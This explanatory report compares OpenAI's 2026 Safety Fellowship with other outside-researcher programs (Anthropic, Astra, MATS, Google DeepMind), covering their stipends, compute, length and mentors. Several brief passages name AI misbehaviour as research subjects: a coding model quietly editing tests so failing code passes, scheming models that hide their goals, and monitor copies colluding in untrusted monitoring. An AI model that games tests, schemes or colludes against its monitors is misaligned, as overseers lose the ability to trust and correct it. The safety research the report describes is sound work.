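# The OpenAI Safety Fellowship compared with other AI developers' fellowships for outside safety researchers

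## What is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship?

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot program in which OpenAI pays people outside the company to do research on AI safety. OpenAI announced it on April 6, 2026, and it runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a regular payment, support for computing costs and guidance from OpenAI mentors. OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, by the end of the program.

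Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, runs a similar program, and independent organizations run others in which employees of the AI companies serve as mentors.

### Labs, safety research and fellows

Frontier labs, or "labs", are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. Much of their research is capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether it comes from the system's own behavior, from people who misuse it or from attackers who break into it. An example of misuse is someone getting instructions for a weapon from a chatbot by rewording the request. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making a system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding model is misaligned if it makes a failing program pass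 by editing the tests without telling the user.

The work varies a good deal. Some researchers do interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for instance by tracing the steps it took to reach an answer. On its alignment blog, Anthropic also describes building "model organisms", which are controlled demonstrations of misalignment that researchers create to learn how such failures might arise. Other researchers attack models to find weaknesses, or build safeguards meant to stop such attacks.

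The balance among these has shifted since chatbots arrived. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that sorts AI research publications by subject, found that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same years robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose together from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, almost vanished, going from 17.6% to 0.6%. (In some years there were fewer than 50 safety papers to count, so the shares for those years are shaky.)

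*Whose Safety?* also classes privacy and fairness as ethics topics, separate from safety. But OpenAI's priority areas for fellows include both ethics and privacy-preserving methods, so "safety" has a broader meaning in the fellowship's name than in that paper.

In AI safety, a research fellowship is a fixed term of paid research under a mentor. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people trying to enter the field, describes such programs as mentored research that produces a paper or a project, and as the most common way for outsiders to move into a research role. The programs usually also aim to train their fellows. GovAI, an institute that studies how to govern AI, runs seasonal fellowships, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists building skills and meeting experts among the benefits, along with carrying out a project.

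A fellowship differs from other ways of working with a lab. An employee draws a salary, works on what the company needs and can usually use its internal systems. An intern is typically a student who joins one of the company's teams for a few months. OpenAI also has a residency, which is much closer to a job than the fellowship is. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), OpenAI pays residents an annualized salary of $210,000 for six months and covers their move to San Francisco.

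Grantees have weaker ties to the company than any of these. They receive money or credits for a project and carry it out themselves. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for use on publicly available models. Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These credits don't cover living expenses. A fellow is also an outsider, but receives enough money to live on and has a mentor.

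The stipend is a regular payment that covers a fellow's living costs during the program. A compute budget is separate money or credits for the computing a project needs. API access lets researchers send inputs to a model and receive outputs over the internet, without seeing its internals. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Parameters are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves.

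### The announcement of April 2026

OpenAI (2026) introduced the fellowship in a six-paragraph announcement, published on both its website and its Alignment Blog. The program is for "external researchers, engineers, and practitioners". Its stated aims are to support independent research on safety and alignment and to "develop the next generation of talent".

The two aims favor somewhat different applicants. Someone with ten years of experience is more likely to produce a strong paper within five months, while a newcomer probably gains more from the mentoring. OpenAI did not rank the aims, but it wrote that it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials, so newcomers who can already do the work have a chance.

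OpenAI named seven priority areas: ethics, testing how safe models are, safety methods that protect people's privacy, robustness, scalable mitigations, agentic oversight and high-severity misuse. The list ends with "among others", so it rules out very little. OpenAI did not define the last four areas it named, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. Robustness is whether a model and its safeguards hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Scalable mitigations are safeguards that keep working as models become more capable and more people use them. Agentic oversight means monitoring AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. High-severity misuse usually refers to things like biological weapons and serious cyberattacks.

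OpenAI is more definite about what it requires by the end of the program. It expects fellows to produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or a dataset. Other researchers could use any of these. However, OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether fellows must publish the result, who owns it, or whether the company reviews it before publication.

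Fellows get a monthly stipend, compute support and continuing mentorship. They can work remotely or use a workspace at Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley that helps run the program. OpenAI gives fellows credits for its API, and possibly other resources, but they "will not have internal system access", according to the announcement. Under the published terms, fellows therefore can't use unreleased models, training code or internal tools.

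OpenAI did not announce the size of the stipend, the number of places or the names of the mentors. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) pointed out that the company also did not explain how the findings would inform its product decisions. Some press coverage focused on the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reported that the announcement came hours after a critical New Yorker investigation of the company.

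### How reliable are the reported terms?

For details of eligibility, pay and benefits, OpenAI referred readers to an application form. Searches in December 2026 found no copy of the form. Outsiders know its terms mainly from websites that reposted them for would-be applicants.

The fullest repost is on Scholars World, a Nigerian site that advertises scholarships, but it may not be fully reliable. It gives the location as San Francisco, where OpenAI's safety teams work, although the fellows' workspace is in Berkeley. It also lists the fellowship as open to "All Countries", which looks like the site's own interpretation.

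Other parts of the text, though, almost certainly came from a form. Scholars World's page includes an instruction for applicants with unusual visa situations to "elaborate in the appropriate section below", but the page has no such section. It also contains the stray words "opens in a new window", which OpenAI's website attaches to its links. Whoever made the page was pasting text, which makes it more useful here than a careful paraphrase because the wording is more likely to be accurate.

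Constellation's material also supports the repost. OpenAI gives applicants a Constellation contact address, so similar wording in the two organizations' forms would not be surprising. The visa line in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications to a different fellowship, matches the one in the repost almost word for word, including a misplaced space before a semicolon. Both documents also cap compute at $15,000 a month. Scholars World could conceivably have confused the two programs, but the stipends differ ($3,850 a week in the repost, $8,400 a month for Astra), so at least the pay figure must come from somewhere else.

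The repost also names 16 potential mentors, and other organizations' pages make four of them plausible. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page includes Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, with a note that they take part through their own organization's safety fellowship. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page from a separate mentoring program, lists Dylan Sam and Kaiwen Wang as OpenAI safety researchers. These pages fall well short of confirming the whole list, and some "potential" mentors may not have ended up with a fellow.

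The repost adds the following to what OpenAI published:

| Term | Announcement by OpenAI | Repost by Scholars World |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | Monthly, no amount given | $3,850 a week |
| Compute | "Compute support", including API credits | As needed, up to about $15,000 a month |
| Hours | No figure | Full-time, 40 hours a week |
| Visas | No mention | J-1 and F-1 routes, possibly others |
| Mentors | OpenAI mentors, no names | 16 potential mentors by name |
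| Models | API credits, no internal access | Mainly open-source models and public APIs, no internal access |
| References | Reference contacts | Reference letters |

On models, the repost has some outside support. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* (2026), a news report from the day after the launch, also has fellows working mainly with open-source models and public APIs, a detail absent from the announcement. ("Open-source" here most likely means what researchers more carefully call open-weight.)

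Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reported, as the repost did, that applicants would need letters of reference. On its page, OpenAI now asks for contacts instead. OpenAI most likely changed the wording while applications were open, so the announcement now online may not be exactly the text of April 6.

Some secondhand accounts of the fellowship are wrong or incomplete. Campus Technology described it as six months long, perhaps because September to February touches six calendar months, but the actual dates span 21 working weeks. *Safety Fellowship*, an AI-generated listing on an effective altruism website, said the source did not specify visa requirements. That was true of the announcement, the listing's only source, but an applicant who relied on the listing would have missed the visa terms in the form.

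OpenAI's own page confirms the dates, the priority areas and the limit on access. The reposted pay and compute figures probably match what applicants saw in spring 2026. There is no public record of whether the fellows who started in September got exactly those terms.

### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

According to OpenAI's timetable, the program is under way, with twelve of its 21 weeks complete by the end of the first week of December. It has no final results yet, and none are due until February.

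OpenAI has disclosed surprisingly little about who is taking part. It promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, but on August 27 the announcement page still didn't list the fellows, the size of the cohort or any projects. In December, searches of the web, news and research papers for the program's name found none of this information elsewhere. Fellows may well have mentioned their places on personal pages or social media, which such searches could easily miss.

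Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on December 2, 2026, analyzes which research topics the field is training people in, using the public project and mentor lists of four programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. It could not have included OpenAI's fellowship, which has no public project list.

It is too early to conclude much from the silence. A pilot has no earlier cohorts to show, and organizers often wait until projects are complete before presenting them. GovAI published an overview of its summer fellows' work on October 19, about seven weeks after the June-to-August program ended. If OpenAI and Constellation took about as long, a list of their fellows' work would appear around the end of March 2027.

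## Which other programs support outside safety researchers?

OpenAI launched its pilot into a field that already had several programs. Outside researchers can also get money or supervision from Anthropic, from Google DeepMind, and from independent organizations that recruit lab staff as mentors. The programs fall into four types, mainly according to who pays the researcher and who supervises the work:

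| Type | Who pays | Who supervises | Main examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab fellowship | The lab | The lab's researchers | OpenAI Safety Fellowship, Anthropic Fellows Program |
| Lab placement | The lab | The lab's researchers | Anthropic Residency, Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship |
| Independent program | The organization that runs it | Mentors from nonprofits, labs and elsewhere | Astra, MATS |
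| Grant or academic award | The lab, sometimes with partners | The researchers themselves, or their university | Google DeepMind's call for multi-agent safety research |

A lab's fellowships and placements have the same funder and supervisors, but placements bring researchers closer to the company's own operations. For example, Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models and outside computing services, while its residents will work with frontier models, and most will work from its San Francisco offices.

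### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship in late 2024, more than a year before OpenAI announced its own, and both companies called their programs pilots. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and match them with its own researchers. Fellows would work 40 hours a week without officially becoming employees. The company wanted each fellow to finish the program as first or joint first author of a research paper.

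The pilot grew out of about a dozen less formal projects that Anthropic's researchers had completed with outsiders in the year before the announcement. One example the company gave tested whether a weaker judge gets closer to the truth when two stronger models argue for opposite answers. Anthropic concluded that it could make faster progress on its own safety priorities by supporting capable people on their first safety project, whatever their previous experience. It designed the pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research.

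Unlike OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's included a planned cohort size and a list of potential mentors.

Anthropic's first fellows started in March 2025. The company had not promised a second cohort, but more followed. By January 2026 it was recruiting for cohorts that would start in May and July, and it had shortened the term to four months. Anthropic now runs several cohorts a year and reviews applications as they arrive. It planned to start another cohort in late September 2026, and the next is due to start in January 2027.

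Anthropic has also extended its program beyond safety, writing in a June 2026 job posting that the safety fellowship had been successful enough to expand to other teams. The program now has five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. Fellows in the reinforcement learning workstream might do capabilities research, such as building training tasks that make Claude, Anthropic's model, better at a subject they know well.

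An Anthropic fellow may be doing no safety research. Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on what it calls "capabilities-focused projects". Anthropic is also working on separate applications for the two groups. In September, the same five tracks were still open for the January cohort, according to a notice to engineering students from USC Viterbi (2026), part of the University of Southern California.

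Anthropic says more than 200 fellows had taken part in its program by autumn 2026. If the pilot stayed within its planned size, more than 185 of them joined in later cohorts, which is very fast growth for a program less than two years old. But Anthropic doesn't break the total down by workstream, so the number who did safety research could be noticeably smaller.

### Placements closer to the lab's own work

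In autumn 2026 Anthropic recruited for two more programs, which bring people from other fields into the company for a few months and don't require a background in machine learning.

Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who will help the company test and improve Claude's reasoning. They will work alongside its research teams from January 12 to May 8, 2027. According to the job posting, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, many of the questions that will shape the future have no single checkable answer, and reasoning well about them takes judgment that experts spend years developing.

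A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist might write modeling problems with known answers. Some of this material would go into evaluations, which measure how well the model reasons, and some into reinforcement learning environments, which are scored practice tasks for training a model. Fellows would also use Claude to work on open problems in their own fields.

It's debatable whether this fellowship counts as support for safety research. Anthropic lists AI safety among the subjects that need expert judgment, and one sample project involves legal datasets relevant to AI policy. But according to the posting, fellows "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities", so much of the work is probably closer to capabilities research.

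Anthropic hires these fellows through an employer of record, an outside firm that formally employs them while they work with Anthropic's teams. They get access to some internal tools and are paid much more than participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The call for applications also spread outside the usual AI safety channels when Crawford (2026) posted *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* on The Faculty Lounge, a blog about law and academia, on October 16, twelve days before applications closed.

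The Anthropic Residency shares its name with an older program. In *Resident*, a job posting online by April 2024, Anthropic offered residencies of six to twelve months to people who wanted to move into machine learning from other fields. Applicants needed to know Python, some mathematics and the basics of deep learning.

The 2026 version is for more senior people. Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to apply by November 22. The company argues that as models improve, research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. Senior people in other technical fields are often already good at this, but they need to learn how frontier AI works.

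A residency lasts six weeks, three months or six months. Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, and each resident gets a mentor, regular one-on-one guidance and time for self-study. Three of the potential mentors, Sara Price, Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks, are also on the June list for the Fellows Program, so the two programs compete to some extent for their time.

Anthropic wants every resident to be ready for full-time AI research, at the company or elsewhere, by the end of the residency. In practice, a residency looks like an extended job trial for both sides, and OpenAI's residency is the same type of program. As of early December 2026, it is too soon for results from either of Anthropic's new placements.

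### Astra and MATS

In an independent program, a separate organization recruits the fellows, pays their stipends, and finds mentors from a range of employers. The two main examples are Astra and MATS, which use lab staff differently.

Astra is Constellation's own fellowship. Fellows spend five months in person at its research center in Berkeley, and the current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, the same months as OpenAI's pilot. Constellation describes the program as fully funded but doesn't name the funder on its program page.

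Constellation's Astra Fellowship has two streams. Fellows in the empirical stream do machine learning research on topics such as alignment, model evaluations and AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. The other stream covers strategy and governance. In its call for applications, *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation asks for people who already know catastrophic AI risk well. Their projects can be very different from a machine learning paper. For example, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, began at Astra.

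Constellation lists 45 mentors for the two streams. Only three work at a lab, two at OpenAI and Joe Benton at Anthropic. All three take part through their own company's fellowship, which Constellation helps run. Five of the other eight empirical mentors work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. In the strategy and governance stream, 13 of the 34 mentors work at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

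Constellation is involved in three of the programs in this comparison. It manages applications, interviews and the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellowship.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) directly recruits lab employees as mentors. In its November 2026 directory, cleverhack calls MATS the largest and best-known technical research program in AI safety. Fellows work full-time with a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and some stay for another six to twelve months. The next cohort starts on January 19, 2027.

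Several mentors work with more than one program. Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Joe Benton are mentors in MATS and potential mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Two researchers could therefore have the same supervisor while one gets a stipend from MATS and the other gets funding from Anthropic.

MATS also has a residency for people who need less supervision. It lasts 6 to 24 months, takes up to 30 residents a year and pays a salary. Residents pursue their own research agendas. MATS provides the program's scientific leadership and runs its operations. Its advisors, some of whom work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mainly give their views at set points, such as admission and progress reviews, and don't supervise daily work.

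Some independent programs are smaller. LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams for 13 weeks, aiming to take one project from first idea to publication. The ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, England, lasts 10 weeks and covers governance as well as technical safety.

### A Google DeepMind stream at MATS

MATS divides its fellows among streams, each with its own mentors and topics. One stream, based in London, has mentors from Google DeepMind, including Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the company's safety and alignment team. According to MATS's applicant page, *Google DeepMind*, the stream is about detecting and reducing the risk from scheming AI, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate.

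Shortly before the program begins, the mentors share a list of proposed projects, each with a primary mentor. Fellows have time to read the relevant research, ask the mentors questions and talk to one another. They then fill in a form ranking their top projects and, if they wish, giving preferences for mentors and teammates. The organizers assign everyone to a project and a team, satisfying as many preferences as they can. The stream expects fellows to be happy working in teams of two or three.

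In one sample project, fellows would build "honeypot" evaluations, which give a model an apparent opportunity to do something harmful and record whether the model takes it. Several others concern untrusted monitoring, in which developers use one copy of a model to watch another copy for signs of sabotage. The two copies might collude, so fellows could look for ways to prevent this or test whether a monitor with extra training in honesty does better.

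Fellows choose from a list of projects written by their mentors. The mentors then give research guidance every week, while fellows run the experiments and make the smaller decisions themselves. A lab's researchers can therefore strongly influence a project even though MATS, not the lab, provides the fellow's stipend.

The arrangement is close to Anthropic's, where mentors also pitch project ideas and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The daily research may feel much the same as in a lab fellowship, and the biggest differences for the fellow may be the program's length and who provides the money.

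### Grants and academic fellowships

Labs also fund outsiders without organizing them into a mentored cohort. In June 2026, Google DeepMind opened a call for proposals worth up to $10 million (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also supports the call. The announcement doesn't list each one's contribution.

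The call is for research on how large numbers of AI agents built by different organizations interact. Most safety evaluations test one model at a time, and Google DeepMind argues that they can miss behavior that emerges only in a group. For example, agents trading with each other might set off an unpredicted burst of economic activity.

Applicants could propose work in any of four areas. They could build realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, or study how groups of agents gain new abilities and how their networks fail. They could also stress-test the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, or develop ways to monitor agents already in use. Applications closed on August 8, and Google DeepMind expected to announce the awards in autumn.

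A grantee has more say over the research question than a fellow in the MATS stream, because grantees write the proposal themselves. But the announcement lists no mentor, workspace or group of fellow researchers, so the grant suits an established academic team better than someone on a first safety project. OpenAI's API credits and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker credits are similar but smaller grants.

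Google DeepMind's academic fellowships give researchers even more freedom, but they are not specifically about safety. The company pays for postdoctoral researchers at universities and research institutes. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *New AI in genomics fellowship with the Sanger Institute and Google DeepMind*, seven British universities had already launched fellowships with the company's money before the institute announced the first one in genomics. Senior Google DeepMind researchers can mentor fellows, but the institute says the company does not direct the research and fellows may pursue any direction they wish. The genomics fellow will have little to do with AI safety, although a fellow at one of the universities could in principle choose to study it.

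Google also has a much larger program for doctoral students. In *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*, Yeh (2026) announced $13 million from Google.org and a new class of 148 fellows. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* that the students also get computing resources and mentorship from Google researchers. It is a mentored fellowship funded by an AI developer's parent company, but its 11 research areas span computer science and AI in general.

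A news search in December 2026 found no mentored safety fellowship run by Google DeepMind itself. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a single search could easily miss a small or very new program. The search did not cover Microsoft, Meta or xAI, any of which may have its own fellowship.

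## How long do the programs last, and what do they pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay their fellows $3,850 a week. That is about twice Astra's rate and 2.4 times the rate at MATS, though MATS also provides housing. The programs' computing budgets differ much less.

The table uses the newest terms available for each program. OpenAI's stipend and compute figures come from Scholars World's repost of the application form, because the company's announcement doesn't include them.

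| | OpenAI | Anthropic Fellows | Astra | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or next term | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Starts January 2027 | September 2026 to February 2027 | January 19 to April 10, 2027 |
| Length | 21 weeks | 4 months | 5 months | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week | $8,400 a month | $1,600 a week |
| Stipend in total | $80,850 | About $65,000 to $67,000 | About $40,000 | $19,200 |
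| Compute budget | As needed, up to about $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month, empirical stream only | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others |
| Compute in total | Up to about $71,500 | About $60,000 | About $71,500 | Up to $48,000 or $24,000 |
| Stipend plus compute | Up to about $152,000 | About $126,000 | About $112,000 | Up to $67,200 or $43,200 |
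| Living costs covered | None listed | None listed | Shared meals | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner |

The row that adds stipend and compute roughly measures what each organizer is prepared to spend on a fellow. It is a poor guide to a fellow's standard of living, because only the stipend can cover living expenses. Some projects also need very little compute.

### How the totals work out

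OpenAI's program lasts 21 full working weeks. At $3,850 a week, a fellow would receive $80,850 if the company pays for every week, including holidays. If it doesn't pay for two weeks around Christmas and New Year, the total would be $73,150.

Anthropic listed a stipend of $3,850 a week in March 2026, and Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, reported the same figure in June for the autumn cohort. Four months' pay at that rate is $65,450 if counted as 17 weeks, or about $66,700 if counted as a third of a year. On its page for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic confirms the length and the compute budget but refers applicants to the job listing for the stipend, so the rate may have changed since.

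Constellation gives the months of Astra's current cohort but not the exact dates. If the dates match those of OpenAI's fellowship, the program lasts about 4.8 months and pays about $40,000 at $8,400 a month, or $42,000 if fellows receive five full payments. The $8,400 rate may be out of date, because Constellation's program page, which describes a five-month program, still shows the January 2026 cohort's timetable.

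The MATS total is the easiest to check, because MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives both the weekly rate and the $19,200 total. In its call for applications, MATS quotes $6,400 a month, which matches that total only if a month means four weeks. Adding about 8% converts this to a calendar-month figure that can be compared with other programs' monthly pay.

### What the stipends are worth

Over a full year, $3,850 a week would come to $200,200, compared with $100,800 at Astra's rate and $83,200 at the MATS rate. An OpenAI fellow and an Astra fellow can work at the same center in Berkeley over the same months, with the OpenAI fellow earning about twice as much.

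OpenAI's reported stipend is $3,850, the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic was already offering that amount in March 2026, a month before OpenAI announced its fellowship, so OpenAI probably matched it. Constellation helps run both programs and may have suggested the figure. Scholars World may also have mixed up the two stipends, but that is less likely.

MATS is harder to compare because it also covers housing, travel and meals. Its stipend is about $340 a week (nearly $1,500 a month) lower than Astra's, but those benefits are probably worth more than that to a fellow who would otherwise have to rent in Berkeley, which would make MATS the better deal. Its stipend is $2,250 a week ($9,750 a month) lower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which is more than the rent on an ordinary apartment.

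Someone who already lives in Berkeley with a family may have little use for MATS housing and would feel the lower stipend much more.

Anthropic also offers fellows "access to benefits", which vary by country, but its listing doesn't specify them. The reposted OpenAI terms include no health insurance or other employee-style benefits, though the form itself may have listed some.

MATS tells participants that they may owe tax on their stipends, depending on the rules where they are resident. It describes the stipend as a private grant from a nonprofit for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar program. OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's listing and Constellation's program page don't mention tax. The totals above are before any tax a fellow might owe.

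### How much time fellows have

At 40 hours a week, a fellow would do 840 hours of research at OpenAI, roughly 690 at Anthropic and 480 at MATS. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably smaller in practice, because OpenAI's dates include the winter holidays and a January-to-May term at Anthropic does not.

Twelve weeks is very little time to learn a subject, run experiments and write a paper, so MATS offers extensions of six or twelve months. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get one, and MATS says about 80% of those who apply succeed. The extension pays $7,680 a month, 20% above the main program's rate, and MATS also arranges funding for housing and compute.

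A MATS fellow who stays for the six-month extension receives another $46,080, for a total of $65,280. An Anthropic fellow earns almost exactly that in four months, but the MATS fellow gets about nine months of paid research and doesn't have to pay for housing. For someone who mainly wants time to develop a research agenda, MATS may well be the better offer despite having the lowest weekly pay.

Anthropic's March listing also mentions a "possible extension" but doesn't give its length or the likelihood of getting one. OpenAI has not announced any extension to its pilot.

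### How the terms have changed

Anthropic's pilot lasted six months. It reportedly paid $2,100 a week and provided about $10,000 a month for research costs, though these figures are less well documented than the current ones. If the earlier figures are right, the weekly stipend has since risen by 83%.

A fellow's total pay has risen much less, because the program is now a third shorter. Twenty-six weeks at $2,100 come to $54,600, so the current total of about $66,000 is only around a fifth higher. Research money per fellow hasn't risen, since six months at $10,000 and four months at $15,000 both come to $60,000. The shorter program means Anthropic can fit three cohorts into a year instead of two.

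The shorter term suits people who can't leave a job or a degree for half a year, but it is worse for projects that go wrong at first. A fellow who abandons an idea after six weeks now has about 11 weeks left, compared with about 20 under the pilot's terms.

MATS raised its terms twice within 2026. For the summer cohort, it offered a $15,000 stipend, or $1,250 a week, and $12,000 for compute over 12 weeks. For autumn, it kept the stipend the same but doubled compute to $8,000 a month. The winter cohort's stipend is 28% higher, and the compute ceiling on technical tracks has doubled again. Many websites still give the $15,000 figure, which no longer applies to new fellows.

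Astra's January 2026 cohort had a main program of about three months, ending on March 31, followed by an extension to the end of June. The current cohort has a single five-month term. Anthropic's program started at six months and Constellation's at three, and their lengths are now within about a month of each other. OpenAI's pilot is at the upper end of the same range. This may be because a newcomer can't be expected to finish a paper in much less than four or five months.

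### British and Canadian stipends

Anthropic pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week and those in Canada C$4,300. Over 17 weeks these come to £39,270 and C$73,100.

The British stipend equals the American one only if a pound is worth $1.67, well above its recent value. Anthropic's residency pay implies a more realistic rate. The residency pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year in the United States, and Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) lists the British range as £265,000 to £375,000, which works out to about $1.32 to $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, a fellow in Britain gets the equivalent of about $3,050 to $3,080 a week, or 20% less than a fellow in the United States.

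Anthropic therefore seems to pay its British residents about the same as its American ones, while its British fellows get a fifth less than its American fellows. Salaries are generally lower in Britain than in the San Francisco area, which could explain the lower stipend, but the company doesn't apply the same discount to senior people. It may have set fellows' pay by local standards and residents' pay by what it takes to attract them.

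For Canada, the two stipends would be equal if a Canadian dollar were worth about 90 US cents. In 2025 it was usually worth around 72 cents, which makes C$4,300 about $3,100, roughly what British fellows get. A 5% move in either currency would change these comparisons by about $150 a week.

### What the compute budget buys

The three programs that quote about $15,000 a month offer it on different terms. OpenAI reportedly provides compute "as needed", up to $15,000, so a fellow whose project needs less compute would get less. Anthropic describes its figure as funding for compute and also pays for other research expenses. Astra's budget is for each fellow in the empirical stream, and Constellation lists no budget for fellows in strategy and governance.

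MATS's compute ceiling for technical tracks now looks slightly higher than the labs'. If its compute month is also four weeks long, its $16,000 a month is $4,000 a week, compared with about $3,460 a week for the labs' $15,000 per calendar month. However, MATS's home page still advertises $24,000 of compute for the whole program, which matches the lower ceiling for non-technical tracks. That may be the amount available on every track, or MATS may not have updated the page.

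The two main ways for fellows to spend a compute budget are renting chips to run open-weight models and paying to use a company's models through its API.

At 2025 prices, a $15,000 budget would have rented about one server of eight AI chips for a month. Cloud companies often rent out chips in servers of that size. Running one nonstop for a month uses about 5,840 chip-hours, which $15,000 would cover at up to about $2.57 per chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI research in 2025, typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour that year. Prices have surely changed since, and newer chips cost more per hour but also get more done.

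One server is enough for a lot of safety research. A fellow could fine-tune small and medium-sized open-weight models (train them further on new data) or spend weeks examining the internals of one. But a server is far too little to train a frontier model. At $2.57 an hour per chip, $15,000 pays for 1,000 chips for less than six hours, and labs use far more chips than that for weeks or months. To study whether removing certain material from a frontier model's original training data would make it safer, a fellow would have to test the idea on a much smaller model and hope the result carried over.

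API companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, $15,000 buys 1.5 billion of them. What that means in practice depends very much on the experiment:

- A short test, with a question and an answer totaling 5,000 tokens, could run 300,000 times.
- A long task for an AI agent, using 5 million tokens, could run only 300 times.

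Three hundred long runs may be plenty for one model, but one group of Anthropic fellows compared 16 models in simulated companies, which would leave fewer than 19 runs for each. If a model did something harmful in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it in 19 runs would be less than one in five. Fellows are therefore most likely to run out of money when they study rare behavior in long tasks. The obvious ways to avoid this are to use cheaper models or shorter scenarios.

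OpenAI says it gives fellows API credits "and other resources as appropriate". Fellows can't use credits for OpenAI's own service to rent chips or to run Claude for comparison with GPT models, so the value of the support depends partly on how flexible OpenAI is about the other resources.

These are still large sums for outside research. The $15,000 monthly ceiling is 15 times what OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives for a year. Thinking Machines Lab's largest safety grants, at $50,000 in credits, would cover a little over three months at that rate.

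### Better-paid placements and full-time jobs

Anthropic pays much more for its two newer placements. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, plus other benefits. That is 1.5 to 2.5 times what someone in the Fellows Program earns in the same time. Anthropic wants people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience for this work, and it is probably competing with salaries at law firms, universities and consultancies.

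The Anthropic Residency pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year:

- Six weeks come to about $40,000 to $58,000.
- Three months come to $87,500 to $125,000.
- Six months come to $175,000 to $250,000.

Even at the bottom of the range, a resident earns about as much in six weeks as an Astra fellow does in five months. Residents also get a dedicated compute budget, but Anthropic hasn't announced its size.

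The nearest equivalent outside the labs is the MATS residency, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year before tax, depending on track, experience and the cost of living near the resident's office. Residents also get health insurance, a retirement plan or pension, paid time off, and compute with no preset cap. OpenAI and Anthropic pay fellows at an annual rate of $200,200, which is within that range, but only for four or five months, and they list far fewer benefits.

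Full-time research jobs at a lab pay even more. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a research job at $315,000 to $340,000 a year that asked for some familiarity with technical AI safety research. It offered $315,000 to $560,000 for an interpretability researcher. Full-time employees also receive equity on top of these salaries.

A fellow's weekly stipend is about 64% of a week's pay at the lowest base salary in those two advertisements. Over the 21 weeks of OpenAI's program, an Anthropic researcher on $315,000 would earn about $127,000, or $46,000 more than an OpenAI fellow. Fellows earn less partly because many are new to safety research and take up a lot of their mentors' time.

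OpenAI's own residents are a closer comparison. Fortune reported their pay in 2025 as $210,000 a year, only about 5% above the fellowship's annualized rate, although residents, unlike fellows, work inside the company.

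## Who can join, where do they work, and how are they chosen?

People who apply to both the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships deal with the same outside organization, Constellation. A single team there supports both programs as well as Astra.

### What Constellation does

Constellation's role is best documented for Anthropic, whose fellowship applications and interviews it manages. In a job listing last published on July 7, Anthropic (2026) calls Constellation its recruiting partner but doesn't say who makes the final choice of fellows.

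How OpenAI and Constellation divide the work is less clear. OpenAI uses a Constellation contact address but writes that "we will review all submissions", so its own staff may review more of the applications.

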